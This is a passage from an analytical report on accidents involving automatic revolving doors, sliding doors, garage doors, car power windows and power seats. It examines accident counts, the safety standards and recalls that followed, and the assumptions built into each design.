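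These figures don't measure risk per passage, because nobody counted the people who walked through the doors. A revolving door at a main entrance may carry thousands of people a day, and a sliding door on an upper floor only a few dozen. The missing counts also make it hard to compare buildings. Shops and department stores had 1.37 accidents per large revolving door, compared with 0.21 in offices. If six or seven times as many people use a shop's door, each passage is equally risky in both places. If the traffic is similar, each passage is riskier in shops, perhaps because they attract more children and older people. We can't tell from the census which explanation is right.

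Reporting was also uneven. Owners had to remember or look up accidents from as long as 12 years before, and 32 of the accidents have no date. A company that kept careful records would look worse than one that kept none. Sliding door accidents were probably undercounted the most, since few people would write down a bump from a sliding door, whereas after the death everyone was looking for accidents with revolving doors. The true difference is likely to be smaller than 90 to 1, but it would take an enormous amount of missing data to eliminate it.

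### Slower doors and people who stood still

The census's table of serious cases is more informative when read in order of date. Four oval revolving doors installed in 1997 at the Takashimaya department store in Osaka injured 13 people in six years, four of them seriously. The store made changes after almost every accident.

In November 1997, an 86-year-old woman entered a revolving door at the store at an angle, outside the sensor's reach. She could not keep up, and the wing pushed her over and broke her hip. The store slowed the door from 2.9 to 2.7 turns a minute. In May 2003, a wing knocked down an 89-year-old woman, who fractured her lower back. The store reduced the speed to 2.6 turns, which it described as the limit of the machine. A month later, a wing knocked down a 75-year-old woman, who broke her thigh bone near the hip. The store ordered parts that would allow 2.4 turns, replaced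 its ultrasonic sensors with infrared ones and put up signs. In July, at 2.4 turns, a door caught an 80-year-old woman against the post and broke her cheekbone. The store added rubber cushions.

The papers for the third meeting, *第３回自動回転ドアの事故防止対策に関する検討会の資料について* (2004), convert these settings into speeds at the edge of the wing. Over the four accidents, the speed fell from 71 to 59 centimetres a second. Takashimaya responded to the injuries, but it seems to have treated each one as a sign that the door was slightly too fast. The door may have been unsuitable for customers in their eighties at any speed it could run.

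A different assumption failed at a Tokyo hotel in January 1999. A 78-year-old man stepped into the revolving door and stood still, because he thought it would carry him along like a moving walkway. The safety device worked, but the door did not stop in time. The wing pushed him over, and he spent two months in hospital with a broken thigh bone. The hotel took no action afterwards.

His mistake was reasonable, because an automatic revolving door moves by itself at about the speed of a moving walkway, and both are found in the same kinds of building. It was also foreseeable, because three years earlier the British standard had contained instructions for designers to allow for people who walk more slowly than the door or stand still inside it. Jackson's warning that a machine can change people's habits applies here too, except that this man's expectations came from a different machine.

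One case involved a safety feature. Revolving doors often have wings that fold flat to let people escape or to prevent damage from strong wind. At an office building in Tokyo, the owner had set the wings to fold automatically when the wind reached 20 metres a second. During a typhoon in June 1997, they folded suddenly as a woman in her thirties was walking out, and she needed three months of treatment for bruises to her head and back. The wings had folded as intended, but nothing in the setting prevented this while somebody was using the door, which is a false assumption about state.

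### The guideline and the foreign standards

The ministries' guideline, *自動回転ドアの事故防止対策に関するガイドラインについて* (2004), limits the speed of the wing's edge to 65 centimetres a second. For a door 4.8 metres across, this is about 2.6 turns a minute. Foreign standards, all voluntary, allowed higher speeds. The table below compares the limits, with stopping distances calculated from the same delay and deceleration as before. The last column counts the serious injuries in the census that happened at or below each limit. The ministries could establish the speed in 13 cases.

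| Limit | Edge speed (cm/s) | Calculated stopping distance | Serious injuries at or below this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European draft, German draft, Australia | 100 | 41 cm | 12 of 13 |
| United States | 92 | 36 cm | 12 of 13 |
| Britain | 75 | 25 cm | 10 of 13 |
| Japanese guideline | 65 | 20 cm | 6 of 13 |
| Japanese guideline, slow mode | 35 | 7 cm | 0 of 13 |

Twelve of the 13 doors were turning within the speed limit in the European draft. According to the committee, importers reported that their doors from Europe conformed to that draft, so conforming to it had evidently not prevented the accidents. The Japanese limit is stricter, but nearly half of the injuries happened at or below it. The slowest of the 13 doors, in a hospital, was moving at 51 centimetres a second when an 81-year-old woman fell and broke her hip. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because few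 doors can have been running that slowly.

The American standard assumes that people walk at 90 centimetres a second. Its speed limit for the edge of the wing is almost exactly the same, and may have come from that assumption. Many people in their eighties walk more slowly, particularly with a stick. The standard is unusually clear written evidence of an assumption about who will use the door.

Slow mode, which is meant for older and disabled people, limits the door to 35 centimetres a second, the usual closing speed for automatic sliding doors in Japan. An owner who lets older and disabled people use the revolving door must run it in this mode with an attendant present. Otherwise, the owner must provide another type of door nearby and direct them to it.

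The guideline requires several layers of protection against crushing. A sensor must detect people before they reach the danger zone, the last 50 cm before the post. A barrier should keep them out, although a second sensor may replace it. If somebody is still caught, the door must stop before the cushions on the wing and the post are fully compressed. A maker can instead fit a clutch or wings that fold under pressure.

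The rule about cushions is demanding. If the two cushions together can compress by 5 cm, a door moving at 65 cm a second would have to brake at 4.2 metres per second squared, more than two and a half times the rate estimated for Mori Tower. But the guideline measures braking distance only from the moment the brakes begin to act, so a door could meet the rule and still squeeze too hard. A delay of a tenth of a second before braking would add 6.5 cm, more than the cushions can compress.

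The European draft set limits on force instead. When the gap was 20 cm or less, a wing could press with at most 400 newtons during the first three-quarters of a second. Force relates more directly to injury, and the committee recommended that a future Japanese standard consider it as well.

The guideline also covers what happens after the sale. The controls must be hard to alter, managers must consult the maker or a maintenance company before changing a safety function, and both managers and makers must report injuries to the authorities. If Roppongi Hills had followed these rules, someone would have had to examine the 135 cm setting before it was put into use.

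### The Door Project

The committee left the police to investigate the cause of the boy's death. Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studies failures, therefore started a private investigation called the Door Project. *A Revolving Door Accident and the Door Structure* (Hatamura, 2014) describes a door with two motors, four braking wheels and seven types of sensor, any of which could trigger the brakes. The project's members built a crash dummy, reconstructed the accident and measured a force of about 6,000 newtons on the trapped head.

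That force is roughly the weight of 600 kilograms, and 15 times what the European draft allowed in a narrow gap. The figure is approximate because a dummy's head does not yield exactly as a child's does, but even half that force would be far above a safe level.

The project also found that European makers had kept large revolving doors light so that they could not hit or squeeze anyone very hard. Hatamura found that this principle was lost as the design developed in Japan, where makers pursued a shiny, luxurious appearance instead. The heavier door then relied on sensors and brakes. Hatamura calls this "artificial safety", in contrast to the "native safety" of a door too light to do much damage even if all its sensors fail. In the terms used for the power window, the makers had replaced a fact that the safety argument depended on, the door's light weight, with several assumptions about sensors.

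Sources differ on how heavy the door was. Many give about 2.7 tonnes, but neither Hatamura's paper nor the official accident summary confirms that figure. If the mass is spread evenly between the axis and the edge, the energy of the turning door is m × v² / 6, where *m* is its mass and *v* is the speed of its edge. At 0.75 metres a second, that is about 250 joules for a 2.7-tonne door and 94 joules for a one-tonne door. Both are well above the 10 joules that the British standard allowed at full speed.

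Hatamura also criticises the designers, owners and managers for concentrating on frequent small accidents and never considering what a serious one would look like. The Takashimaya record fits this description. But the small accidents were informative too, since doors at Roppongi Hills had already trapped several people, including a child of the same age. Light wings are a remedy for crushing, but it takes little force to knock over a frail person, so most of the serious injuries in the census might have happened even with a light door. The remedy for such falls is to make the door turn slowly.

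Most people in Japan expect the courts to find the cause of an accident as well as the people responsible. Hatamura argues at the end of the paper that specialist investigators, rather than the courts, should find the cause. The 2005 convictions established who had been negligent but did not explain how a light door had become a heavy one, because no defendant had to answer that question.

### Sliding doors since 2004

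Japan has over 2 million automatic doors, and more than nine-tenths of them are sliding doors, according to the Consumer Safety Investigation Commission's report *消費者安全法第23条第１項の規定に基づく事故等原因調査報告書* (2021). The commission opened its inquiry after an accident in June 2018. A woman in her eighties was following another customer into a shop when the fully open door began to close and hit her. She fell backwards and broke her thigh bone.

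The commission found very different accident totals in different sources, though any of them would have looked plausible by itself. A national database contained 68 accidents from about five and a half years, or 12 a year. The door makers' association received about 130 reports a year. The Tokyo Fire Department's ambulance records contained 437 cases from 2015 to 2019, or 87 a year in Tokyo alone, about seven times the database's annual figure for the whole country.

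The association had no reports of deaths. Its figures suggest about 6 or 7 reported accidents a year per 100,000 doors, but this too is a rate per door and includes only accidents that owners chose to report. The victims were similar to those of the revolving doors. A notice from the health ministry, *自動ドアの事故防止に関する情報提供について* (2021), reports that accidents were concentrated among children up to nine and older people, with most occurring in shops, followed by medical and care facilities.

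Standing still in an automatic sliding doorway is also hazardous. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency explained in *建物の出入口にある自動ドアでの事故に気を付けましょう！* (2018) that if a typical sliding door traps a person, it does not reopen unless its sensor detects movement. A trapped person may be unable to move much. The agency advised people not to stop between the doors.

Osaka Prefecture publishes short descriptions of the accidents that building owners report to it. *令和元年度特定設備事故届出状況（自動ドア）*, the list for the 2019 fiscal year, has three cases. In two of them, a person over 65 was standing in a shop doorway when the door closed and knocked them over. One owner responded by widening the sensor's range, which suggests a false assumption about perception. The other had the sensor checked and a circuit board replaced, so the door may have malfunctioned and the case remains undetermined. In the 2022 list, a person over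 65 stopped in the middle of a doorway, and the closing door made them fall and break a thigh bone.

Small children have a different kind of accident. In the 2024 list, a two-year-old girl put her hands on a glass door, which slid open and pulled her arm into the gap beside the frame. The owner planned no new measures because the door already had stickers warning people about their fingers, though a child that age can't read them.

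## Injury counts and safety rules: garage doors and power windows

Japan took its census of revolving doors only once, so the census could not show whether the new guideline reduced accidents. U.S. regulators counted child deaths under automatic garage doors for about two decades, before and after Congress changed how the machines had to work. Regulators also changed the rules for power windows, though they counted those deaths less consistently. These two cases are a rare chance to check whether fewer people die once designers stop relying on a false assumption.

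### Children under garage doors

In 1983, CPSC knew of at least nine deaths involving electric garage doors in three years. The latest victim was a nine-year-old boy in Summit, New Jersey. Some children had made a game of pressing the button to close the door and racing out before it shut, and the agency said parents could have prevented some of the deaths by stopping this game. By 1989 the count had reached 36. In *36 Children Fatalities Parents Hold The Key To Garage Door Deaths*, the agency urged parents to keep remote controls in the glove compartment and put wall buttons out of children's reach.

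The doors were safe only on the assumption that people would not be underneath when they came down. The advice to parents was an attempt to make that assumption true, but adults press the button too. *Automatic garage door openers* (1996), a study in the journal *Pediatrics*, mentions an accident in which an adult started the door and left before it had closed.

According to CPSC's *Non Reversing Garage Door Openers A Hazard*, some old openers merely stopped when the door hit something, which left it resting on whoever was underneath. Others had a device that was supposed to reverse the door, but age, poor installation or poor maintenance could make it unreliable. In 1982 a voluntary standard from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing organisation, covered openers that reversed automatically. Congress made reversal compulsory in 1990. CPSC (1991) set out what every opener made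 from January 1991 had to do:

- reverse the door within two seconds after it touches a two-inch-high block on the floor;
- re-open the door within 30 seconds of the start of its descent if it has not reached the floor;
- stop the closing door if somebody presses the button again;
- allow a person to detach the door from the motor by hand.

The 30-second rule was a backup. If the opener did not react to a child but could sense that the door had not closed fully, it would still lift the door.

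### Why reversing on contact was not enough

The block used in the official test is more rigid than a child. Researchers in the *Pediatrics* study tested 50 openers with a block of wood and with a child-sized resuscitation mannequin lying on its back. The door failed to reverse on the wood with six openers (12%) and on the mannequin with 20 (40%), so at least 14 openers passed the wood test but failed with the mannequin.

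This is probably because a chest gives way under the door, so the resistance builds up more slowly than it does against wood. The test therefore assumed that an opener able to detect a wood block could also detect a child. Some of the 50 openers may have been older than the 1990 law, so the failure rate shouldn't be applied to new ones. The comparison between wood and mannequin is still sound, because the researchers used the same openers for both. They suggested that homeowners test their doors with a large roll of paper towels, which gave results close to the mannequin's.

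Congress had already asked for a second safeguard. DASMA's *15 YEARS AGO*, a history by the door makers' trade association, explains that the 1990 law left UL to decide which devices would qualify. In December 1991, UL approved two kinds, a light beam across the doorway and a sensor along the door's edge (DASMA, 2014). Every opener made from January 1993 needed one of them or something equally protective. California, Minnesota and New York passed similar laws. Those three states and Indiana also required technicians to test the reversing mechanism whenever they serviced an older opener, which covered openers that a rule for new products could not.

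A light beam can stop the door before it touches anyone, however soft the person's body is, but the beam has to be 4 to 6 inches above the floor. *Update of Automatic Garage Door and Garage Door Openers Entrapment Incidents* (Hooper, CPSC, 2003) describes two cases in which it was 21 inches up. One child died and another was injured. A child lying on the floor would be well below a beam at that height, just as the boy at Mori Tower was too short for the ceiling sensor. In one of the two cases, the father had installed the sensor himself.

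### Garage-door deaths before and after the law

CPSC's figures allow a rough comparison of three periods. The middle period's count of 16 deaths is the 62 that Hooper gives for March 1982 to November 1996 minus the 46 that CPSC had confirmed by the end of 1990.

| Period | Child deaths reported | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 to December 1990 | 46 | 5.2 |
| January 1991 to November 1996 | 16 | 2.7 |
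| December 1996 to December 2001 | 4 | 0.8 |

If the rate of the 1980s had continued, about 26 children would have died in the last period. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 26 to four. Late reporting could explain a little of it, since CPSC learned of 12 injuries from 1989 to 1996 only after November 1996. But Hooper's search ran until mid-2003, which left at least 18 months for late reports of deaths to arrive. More homes probably had automatic openers by then, in which case the risk per opener fell even further than the rate of deaths did.

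The law's share of the fall is harder to establish. The rate had roughly halved by the mid-1990s, when many of the openers in use must have been older than the law. One opener in Hooper's cases dated from the mid-1970s. Openers that met the voluntary 1982 standard, the technicians' tests and the growing publicity may all have helped. But warnings alone had achieved little. CPSC was already warning parents in 1983, and about five children a year still died for the rest of the decade. The redesign was probably the main cause, but the figures can't show how much was due to reversal on contact and how much to the light beam.

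The remaining cases were different. Of the 26 incidents Hooper describes, reported between December 1996 and June 2003, at least six involved a spring that had broken or come loose, and at least five involved a reversing mechanism that failed. Many were therefore malfunctions, or failures of upkeep if the design relied on the owner to notice the fault. A new specification failure also appeared. CPSC's *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* (2004) reported that several children had become trapped under partly open doors, and that agency staff were working with UL to change the standard.

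The agency's totals don't match exactly. CPSC's *Government And Industry Move To Reduce Garage Door Opener Child Entrapment Deaths* gives 48 deaths in 1992, while an internal memorandum from July of that year gives 51. A later leaflet, CPSC's *Non-Reversing Automatic Garage Door Openers Are a Hazard*, puts the total since March 1982 at about 73, seven more than in the table. The extra deaths may have happened after 2001 or reached the agency late. The leaflet's average of about three deaths a year doesn't show how steeply deaths fell.

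### What the window standard assumed

The federal standard for power windows, FMVSS 118, took effect in 1971. It covers windows, internal partitions and sunroofs, but not power seats, which were the subject of a 2026 recall. From the start, it relied on the ignition key, on the assumption that a key in the ignition meant someone was supervising.

In 1991, carmakers wanted to sell remote controls that closed the windows from outside the car. NHTSA allowed the remotes to work only within 6 metres, or 11 metres if they needed a clear line of sight, so that the person pressing the button would probably see a child in the window. Windows that reversed automatically and passed a strict test could instead close without a key, from any distance or even by themselves when it rained. By 2009, no maker had certified a car under this second option.

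NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Power-Operated Window, Partition, and Roof Panel Systems* (2004) responded to three petitions for safer power windows. Michael Garth Moore, an Ohio lawyer, asked in 1995 for automatic reversal and for switches that could not close a window when pressed down. David Little, a lawyer who represented the families of five victims, made much the same request in January 2003. A coalition led by the Center for Auto Safety petitioned that August and listed 33 children killed since 1971.

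The coalition pointed out that 18 of the 33 had died in the previous seven years, compared with 15 in the 25 years before that, or about four times as many per year. But power windows had become more common too. In North America, 19% of cars made in 1971 had them, and 62% of those made in 1994. By 2004, nearly 91% of new vehicles sold in the United States had them, according to Work Truck (2004). The increase in power windows could account for most of the rise in deaths, so the figures don't show that each window had become more dangerous.

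NHTSA proposed a test for power window switches in 1996 but did not adopt one until 2004. Carmakers had objected that nobody had shown a need for it and that the key requirement was enough. Toyota wanted an exemption for switches that the driver could easily see and reach. Honda wanted one for switches too far from the window for a child to lean on the switch while in the window's path. NHTSA estimated that a tall six-year-old could stretch about five feet, and concluded that few switches are farther than that from the window.

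### The evidence against rocker and toggle switches

Besides the rocker switches already described, many cars had toggle switches, small levers that close the window when pushed one way and open it when pushed the other. A knee, foot or elbow could operate either kind, but pressing down on a pull-to-close switch can only open the window.

NHTSA found nine deaths since 1994 in which a child had been alone in a car and the type of window switch was known. None of the cars had pull-to-close switches. But few American cars had such switches when some of the accidents happened, which weakens the evidence that they are safer. If one car in five had them and they were no safer than other switches, there would still be about a 13% chance that none of the nine deaths involved one.

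The evidence of how these accidents happen is stronger. People rarely witness the fatal ones, but the agency's complaints database included near misses in which adults had seen a child close the window by kneeling or standing on a switch. In at least one case, a dog closed it. Death certificates seldom include this kind of detail.

### An artificial knee

The 2004 rule requires automakers to design switches so that a child cannot close a window by kneeling on the switch. To test this, NHTSA needed a standard object to represent a child's knee.

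To size the test device, NHTSA used measurements of 212 children aged between two and three and a half. Their knees were 66 mm wide on average, and the narrowest was about 53 mm. These measurements suggested a diameter of about 50 mm. NHTSA chose 40 mm because the kneecap is narrower than the whole knee, one of the victims had been only 22 months old, and the agency wanted a margin of safety. The device was a smooth, rigid hemisphere with a rod attached to its flat side so that a tester could push it.

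The force came from the weight of a child. A heavy two-year-old weighs about 13.8 kg:

force = 13.8 kg × 9.8 m/s² ≈ 135 newtons

The tester may press the hemisphere against the switch at any angle, with any force up to 135 newtons, and the window must not begin to close. Most switches respond to far less force, so the high limit matters mainly for recessed switches, where a weak surround might bend and let a knee reach the switch.

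Safety groups objected that the ball was too large. NHTSA had proposed a diameter of 25 mm in 1996, and a smaller ball reaches deeper into a recess. If a ball of radius *r* rests on the edges of a slot of width *w*, it dips below them by

depth = r − √(r² − (w/2)²)

The final test's 20 mm radius gives a depth of 4 mm in a slot 24 mm wide, while the 12.5 mm radius proposed in 1996 gives 9 mm. A switch 6 mm below the surface would pass the final test and fail the proposed one. The groups argued that a child's toes, knuckles or elbows could still reach such a switch. NHTSA replied that adults have to reach it with their fingers, and that it had found no injury in which anything smaller than a knee had pressed the switch.

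The rule exempts overhead switches that must be held down to close the window, because occupants can't accidentally kneel on them. It also exempts windows that pass the strict reversal test. Makers had until October 2008 to comply, which let them change the switches during ordinary redesigns at almost no cost. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent at least one death and one serious injury a year.

### The ban on switches that close when pushed

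A recessed rocker switch could pass the knee test, so the 2004 rule did not ban rockers. Safety groups took their case to Congress, which in August 2005 ordered NHTSA to require switches that raise the window only when pulled up or out. The agency did so in a 2006 rule with the same title. It had preferred a performance test because that allows for new designs, and it kept the knee test as well, in case a badly designed pull switch could still close a window by accident.

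The 2006 rule also corrected the test object that represents a child's knee, which had been a hemisphere. Toyota and General Motors had found that its sharp rim, which no child's knee has, could slip into the hollow meant for a fingertip and lift a pull-to-close switch, so a safe design might fail the test. NHTSA went back to a complete ball, now made of stainless steel, with a radius of 20 mm ± 0.2 mm.

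The knee test took effect in October 2008 as planned. Some makers had already redesigned their switches to pass it without making them pull-to-close, so NHTSA's July 2008 rule gave them until October 2010 to meet that additional requirement. The pull-to-close requirement applies only to windows, and sunroof and partition switches may still be push-to-close if they pass the knee test.

### The adult who doesn't see the child

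Switch design cannot prevent an injury when the person using the switch means to close the window. A driver can raise a rear window from the front seat without noticing that a child's head or hand is in the gap. Safety here also depends on an assumption about behaviour, that whoever holds the switch will see an obstruction and let go.

Automatic reversal addresses this hazard by detecting the obstruction itself. The American and European tests both limit the squeeze to 100 newtons, but they use rods of different stiffness to represent the body. A softer rod gives the window longer to react before the force reaches the limit:

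time to react = force limit / (stiffness × closing speed)

The European test uses a rod with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, which allows a window moving at 100 mm a second to squeeze it for 0.1 seconds and 10 mm before reversing. The American test for small openings uses a rod that represents a finger, with a stiffness of 65 newtons per millimetre, and allows only about 0.015 seconds and 1.5 mm. The European test should prevent strangulation but might permit some injuries to small fingers. NHTSA suspected that its stricter test had discouraged manufacturers from certifying any reversing windows.

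The force limit protects a child only if the squeeze is brief. Kids and Car Safety, a group that campaigns on dangers to children in and around cars, states in *Power Window Facts* that 22 pounds of force is enough to suffocate or injure a young child. This is about 98 newtons, almost exactly the limit in both tests. A window that kept pressing on a child's neck with that force could kill, so protection depends on the reversal as much as on the limit. Some cars let the driver override the reversal system by holding the switch, which could defeat it in the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Even without an override, the system may not respond adequately, which is why Tesla issued a recall in 2022.

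### The 2009 proposal

Under a law signed in February 2008, NHTSA had to consider requiring automatic reversal on all power windows. In its response, published in the Federal Register (2009), the agency estimated that power windows caused about six deaths and 1,955 injuries a year. Twelve of the injuries were critical, such as brain damage from strangulation. The rest were mostly to hands and fingers, and nearly nine-tenths of them were minor.

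NHTSA then subtracted the harm that safer switches would prevent. It put that share at 50 to 75% of deaths and used the midpoint:

remaining deaths = 6 × (1 − 0.625) ≈ 2 a year

The estimate of 50 to 75% was based on very few cases. The agency had found 12 deaths in the records for 2003 and 2004, but only three were recorded in enough detail to judge what could have prevented them. A safer switch could have prevented all three.

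NHTSA's proposal required reversal only on one-touch windows, which keep closing after a brief tap on the switch. The agency reasoned that someone holding a switch down can release it in an emergency. But as far as the agency knew, every one-touch window in the United States already reversed. It described one documented case of a driver closing a rear window on a child, and that car did not have one-touch closing, so the proposal would not have required its window to reverse.

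The agency compared five options. The last column converts injuries into fractions of a life and divides the total cost by the result.

| Option | Annual cost | Deaths prevented | Injuries prevented | Cost per equivalent life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-touch windows, European test (proposed) | Near $0 | 0 | Near 0 | Not applicable |
| All side windows, European test | $149.4 million | 2 | 850 | $18.0–22.6 million |
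| All side windows, American test | $588.1 million | 2 | 997 | $63.7–80.0 million |
| One-touch windows, American test | $144.6 million | 0 | 40 | $438.3–550.3 million |
| Rear side windows only, European test | $91.8 million | 2 | Unknown | Not calculated |

The second option would cost $149.4 million a year. Makers fitted about 49.0 million power windows a year, of which 24.1 million already had automatic reversal, and adding it to the other 24.9 million would cost $6 each. In 1996 the agency had estimated the price at about $100 a window.

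The rear-window option deserved more attention. Because most children sit in the back, it would have prevented the same two deaths for about three-fifths of the cost. NHTSA couldn't estimate how many injuries it would prevent because hospital records rarely show which window caused them.

### The case for requiring reversal everywhere

Safety groups had argued since 2004 that FMVSS 118, the federal standard for power windows, was flawed because it depended on parents' vigilance, which sometimes fails. They thought it was better to change the windows themselves, as regulators had done with garage doors. The groups also thought the official figures were far too low, because many accidents are never reported to an agency, and they estimated that children were alone with working power windows thousands of times a day.

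In The Safety Record's *NHTSA Rejects Auto-Reverse Petition; New Rule Prohibits Rocker and Toggle Window Switches* (2006), Janette Fennell, president of Kids and Cars, said that the type of switch made no difference because someone other than the victim almost always closed the window. She also said that most European cars already had reversing windows, and that European buyers of a Ford Focus got them while American buyers could not even order them as an option. In a 1997 NHTSA study, 88% of the injured were hurt when somebody unintentionally closed a window on a hand, finger or wrist.

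After the 2009 proposal, the groups commissioned a survey. Kids and Car Safety states that over 30 million American adults had been hurt when someone else closed a car window, or knew someone who had been. AI Online's *New data refutes NHTSA findings exposes real danger of vehicle power windows* contrasts the groups' claim of tens of millions of injuries with NHTSA's estimate of under 2,000.

### The agency's reply

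In the 2006 rule, NHTSA rejected the claim that its standard depended on constant supervision. It said parents only had to take the key, which they needed to do anyway to stop a child from starting the engine or putting the car in gear, and that safer switches would protect children even when parents forgot. The agency knew of only one documented death in which a driver might have closed a window on a child without noticing, and it had found no verified case of a child deliberately using a switch to trap another. It argued that it could not write a rule for every conceivable risk, especially an expensive rule without data to show a need.

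NHTSA withdrew the proposal in a 2011 notice. It accepted that there might be many minor injuries, but said the survey could not show how many happened each year. Of 1,001 people questioned, 33 had been injured by a window at some time in their lives, and only three had sought medical attention. The survey included no questions about what the injuries were or what kind of window had caused them.

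The agency had also decided that it had overestimated the value of preventing a pinched finger. Its 2009 calculation had used $16,799, the average cost of a minor injury in a crash, but people in crashes often have several injuries at once. NHTSA concluded that it could not tell whether a broad requirement would be reasonable. It also dropped the narrow rule for one-touch windows because makers were already voluntarily fitting them with automatic reversal, but it promised to reconsider if any maker stopped.

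### What the dispute depended on

By 2009 the two sides agreed on the price, which is $6 a window according to NHTSA and $5 to $6 according to Kids and Car Safety. They disagreed about how many injuries there were and how much weight to give each one.

The calculation was more sensitive to minor injuries than either side's emphasis on deaths suggests. At $18.0 to $22.6 million per equivalent life, a cost of $149.4 million corresponds to roughly seven or eight equivalent lives a year, of which only two are actual deaths and the rest are injuries. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at about $6 million at the time, so the benefits would have matched the cost at about 25 equivalent lives a year. Preventing roughly 6,000 more minor injuries a year, at the crash value of $16,799 each, would have been enough.

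The groups' survey weakly suggests numbers of that size. Three of its 1,001 respondents needed medical attention, which would correspond to about 700,000 American adults, or about 20,000 injuries a year over 35 years. This estimate rests on three people's memories, and some of their injuries could have been trivial. The claim of tens of millions covers whole lifetimes and counts people who merely knew a victim, so several respondents could have reported the same injury. NHTSA was right that the survey couldn't support a reliable annual figure. But the lack of data was a less convincing reason to stop, because NHTSA could have commissioned a better survey itself.

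The rules for power windows differ from those for garage doors partly because different bodies decided them. Congress itself required garage door openers to reverse, but it asked NHTSA to decide whether reversal was reasonable, practicable and appropriate for windows, and the agency used a cost-benefit calculation to decide. A house usually needs one or two openers, whereas a car has about four power windows, so the same kind of protection costs more in total even when each unit is cheap.

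### Did safer switches reduce the deaths?

Kids and Car Safety credits safer switches with a drastic fall in the number of children strangled by power windows. This is plausible because a knee pressing down can't close a window whose switch must be pulled up. However, the official counts are too small and inconsistent to confirm the claim.

A change in method probably explains part of the apparent fall from five window deaths in 1998 to about 1.5 a year by 2002, because NHTSA reviewed death certificates for 1998 but only news stories for the later years. For 2003 and 2004, NHTSA (2009) gives an average of five window deaths a year among children 14 and under, while the Federal Register proposal, using death records from the same two years, gives six. These higher figures reflect a change in how the agency counted, since windows can hardly have become four times as dangerous between 2002 and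 2003.

Even with perfect counting, numbers this small would make it hard to tell whether the rules worked. Deaths averaged 2.2 a year from 1998 to 2002. If the rules had halved that rate, there would be about 11 deaths in the five years before them and five or six in the five years after. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. Comparing ten years on each side, with about 22 deaths before and 11 after, would still leave some doubt.

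The danger also had no clear end date. About 55% of the vehicles General Motors sold in 2004 already had pull-to-close switches, as did most models that Japanese makers sold in America, but cars with exposed rocker switches stayed on the road long after October 2008. Safer switches therefore spread over perhaps 20 years, during which parents' habits and the number of power windows also changed. The garage-door figures support a much firmer conclusion because the fall was larger and CPSC's definition of a case changed less.

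The latest official counts don't resolve the question. NHTSA's notes on deaths from 2005 to 2007 and from 2008 to 2011 combine children caught by closing power windows with those caught in partly open windows that weren't moving. A safer switch can prevent only the deaths caused by closing windows. The most recent official estimate for power windows alone appears to be six deaths a year, based on records from 2003 and 2004.

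Fennell's campaign group had counted at least 59 child deaths from power windows since 1962 when The Safety Record reported on it in 2006, and Kids and Car Safety now gives a total of nearly 100. The group may have found older cases since 2006, so the difference between the totals is not a count of recent deaths. As of 2026, no public source establishes how many children power windows kill each year, or how many of those deaths involve a driver who didn't see the child.

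## Recall filings: power seats, automatic windows and electronic car doors

Counts of deaths and injuries seldom show why a device hurt someone. In a US recall filing, the maker has to tell NHTSA what is wrong with the product and what it will change. The filing contains little about the victims, but that information is often enough to distinguish a false assumption in the specification from a badly made part.

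### How to read a filing

A Part 573 report covers the defect's history and the remedy. It also has fields for the cause and for the "estimated percentage with defect", the share of recalled vehicles that the maker believes have the fault.

Kia recalled front seats in the Telluride, an SUV, in February 2026 because of an ordinary malfunction that might keep a seatback from holding its occupant in some rear-end crashes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V105* (2026), Kia gave the cause as an improperly manufactured recliner, the mechanism that tilts the seatback. It estimated that 1% of 85,448 vehicles, or about 850, had the defect. The remedy was a seatback with a properly manufactured recliner and no change to the design.

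Hyundai's recall of power rear seats in its Palisade SUV, three weeks later, looks different. In the April version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V160* (2026), Hyundai estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, attributed it to the seats' control logic and offered new software. When the figure is 100% and the remedy is a changed design, the factory probably built every unit as designed, and the design was at fault.

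This inference isn't always safe, because a maker may enter 100% before it knows the cause. Hyundai did this in the March version of the same report, where it wrote that it was still assessing the root cause. At that stage, the figure can only have meant that Hyundai couldn't rule out any of the vehicles. The April version is better evidence because it also gives a cause.

A bad design can also cause harm by breaking a part. Hyundai recalled 46,787 of the same Palisades over a third-row seat-belt buckle, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V169* (2026). The wire inside was shorter than the belt's webbing, so a hard pull could damage it and leave the car unable to detect whether the belt was fastened. The remedy was a wire 110 mm longer. Hyundai again entered 100% as the share of cars with the defect. Every car had the short wire, but Hyundai knew of only five in which the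 fault had appeared. A damaged wire is a malfunction under the coding rule, although Hyundai had also misjudged how people handle the buckle and surveyed company cars to find out.

Other filings list no cause. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 1.1 million cars because their windows might reverse too late. It estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect but reported no cause (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-702*, 2022). Tesla's technicians had seen more variation between tests than they expected, so some of the windows may have been within the legal limits.

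| Recall | Vehicles | Estimated share with defect | Stated cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia Telluride front seatbacks | 85,448 | 1% | Improperly manufactured recliner | Properly manufactured recliner |
| Hyundai Palisade power seats | 61,097 | 100% | Seat logic may not detect contact | New software |
| Hyundai Palisade seat-belt buckle | 46,787 | 100% | Sudden tension damages the wire | Longer wire |
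| Tesla windows | 1,096,762 | 100% | Not reported | Recalibrated software |

A low percentage doesn't prove a malfunction either. If Hyundai had counted only the Palisades whose owners had made claims about the seats, it would have entered about 0.03%. The remedy is usually more reliable, because if a maker has to change the design of every new vehicle, the cause is unlikely to be a bad batch of parts.

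### The Palisade's power seats

In the Limited and Calligraphy versions of the 2026 Palisade, motors can fold the rear seats flat to make room for cargo. A "one-touch" button also tilts a second-row seat and slides it forward to let people climb into the third row. Consumer Reports' *Hyundai Issues Recall for Palisade After Child's Death* describes seat controls in the cargo area, in the second row and on the car's touchscreen. The seats had what Hyundai calls anti-pinch logic, software meant to react when a moving seat touches a person or object.

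On 7 March 2026, a two-year-old girl in Ohio died in an accident involving the power rear seats of a Hyundai Palisade, according to Edmunds' *Hyundai Palisade and Kia Telluride Officially Recalled Following Fatal Rear Seat Accident*. Local media reported that a seat had folded onto her while she sat in the third row. Hyundai's filings do not record who pressed the switch or from where.

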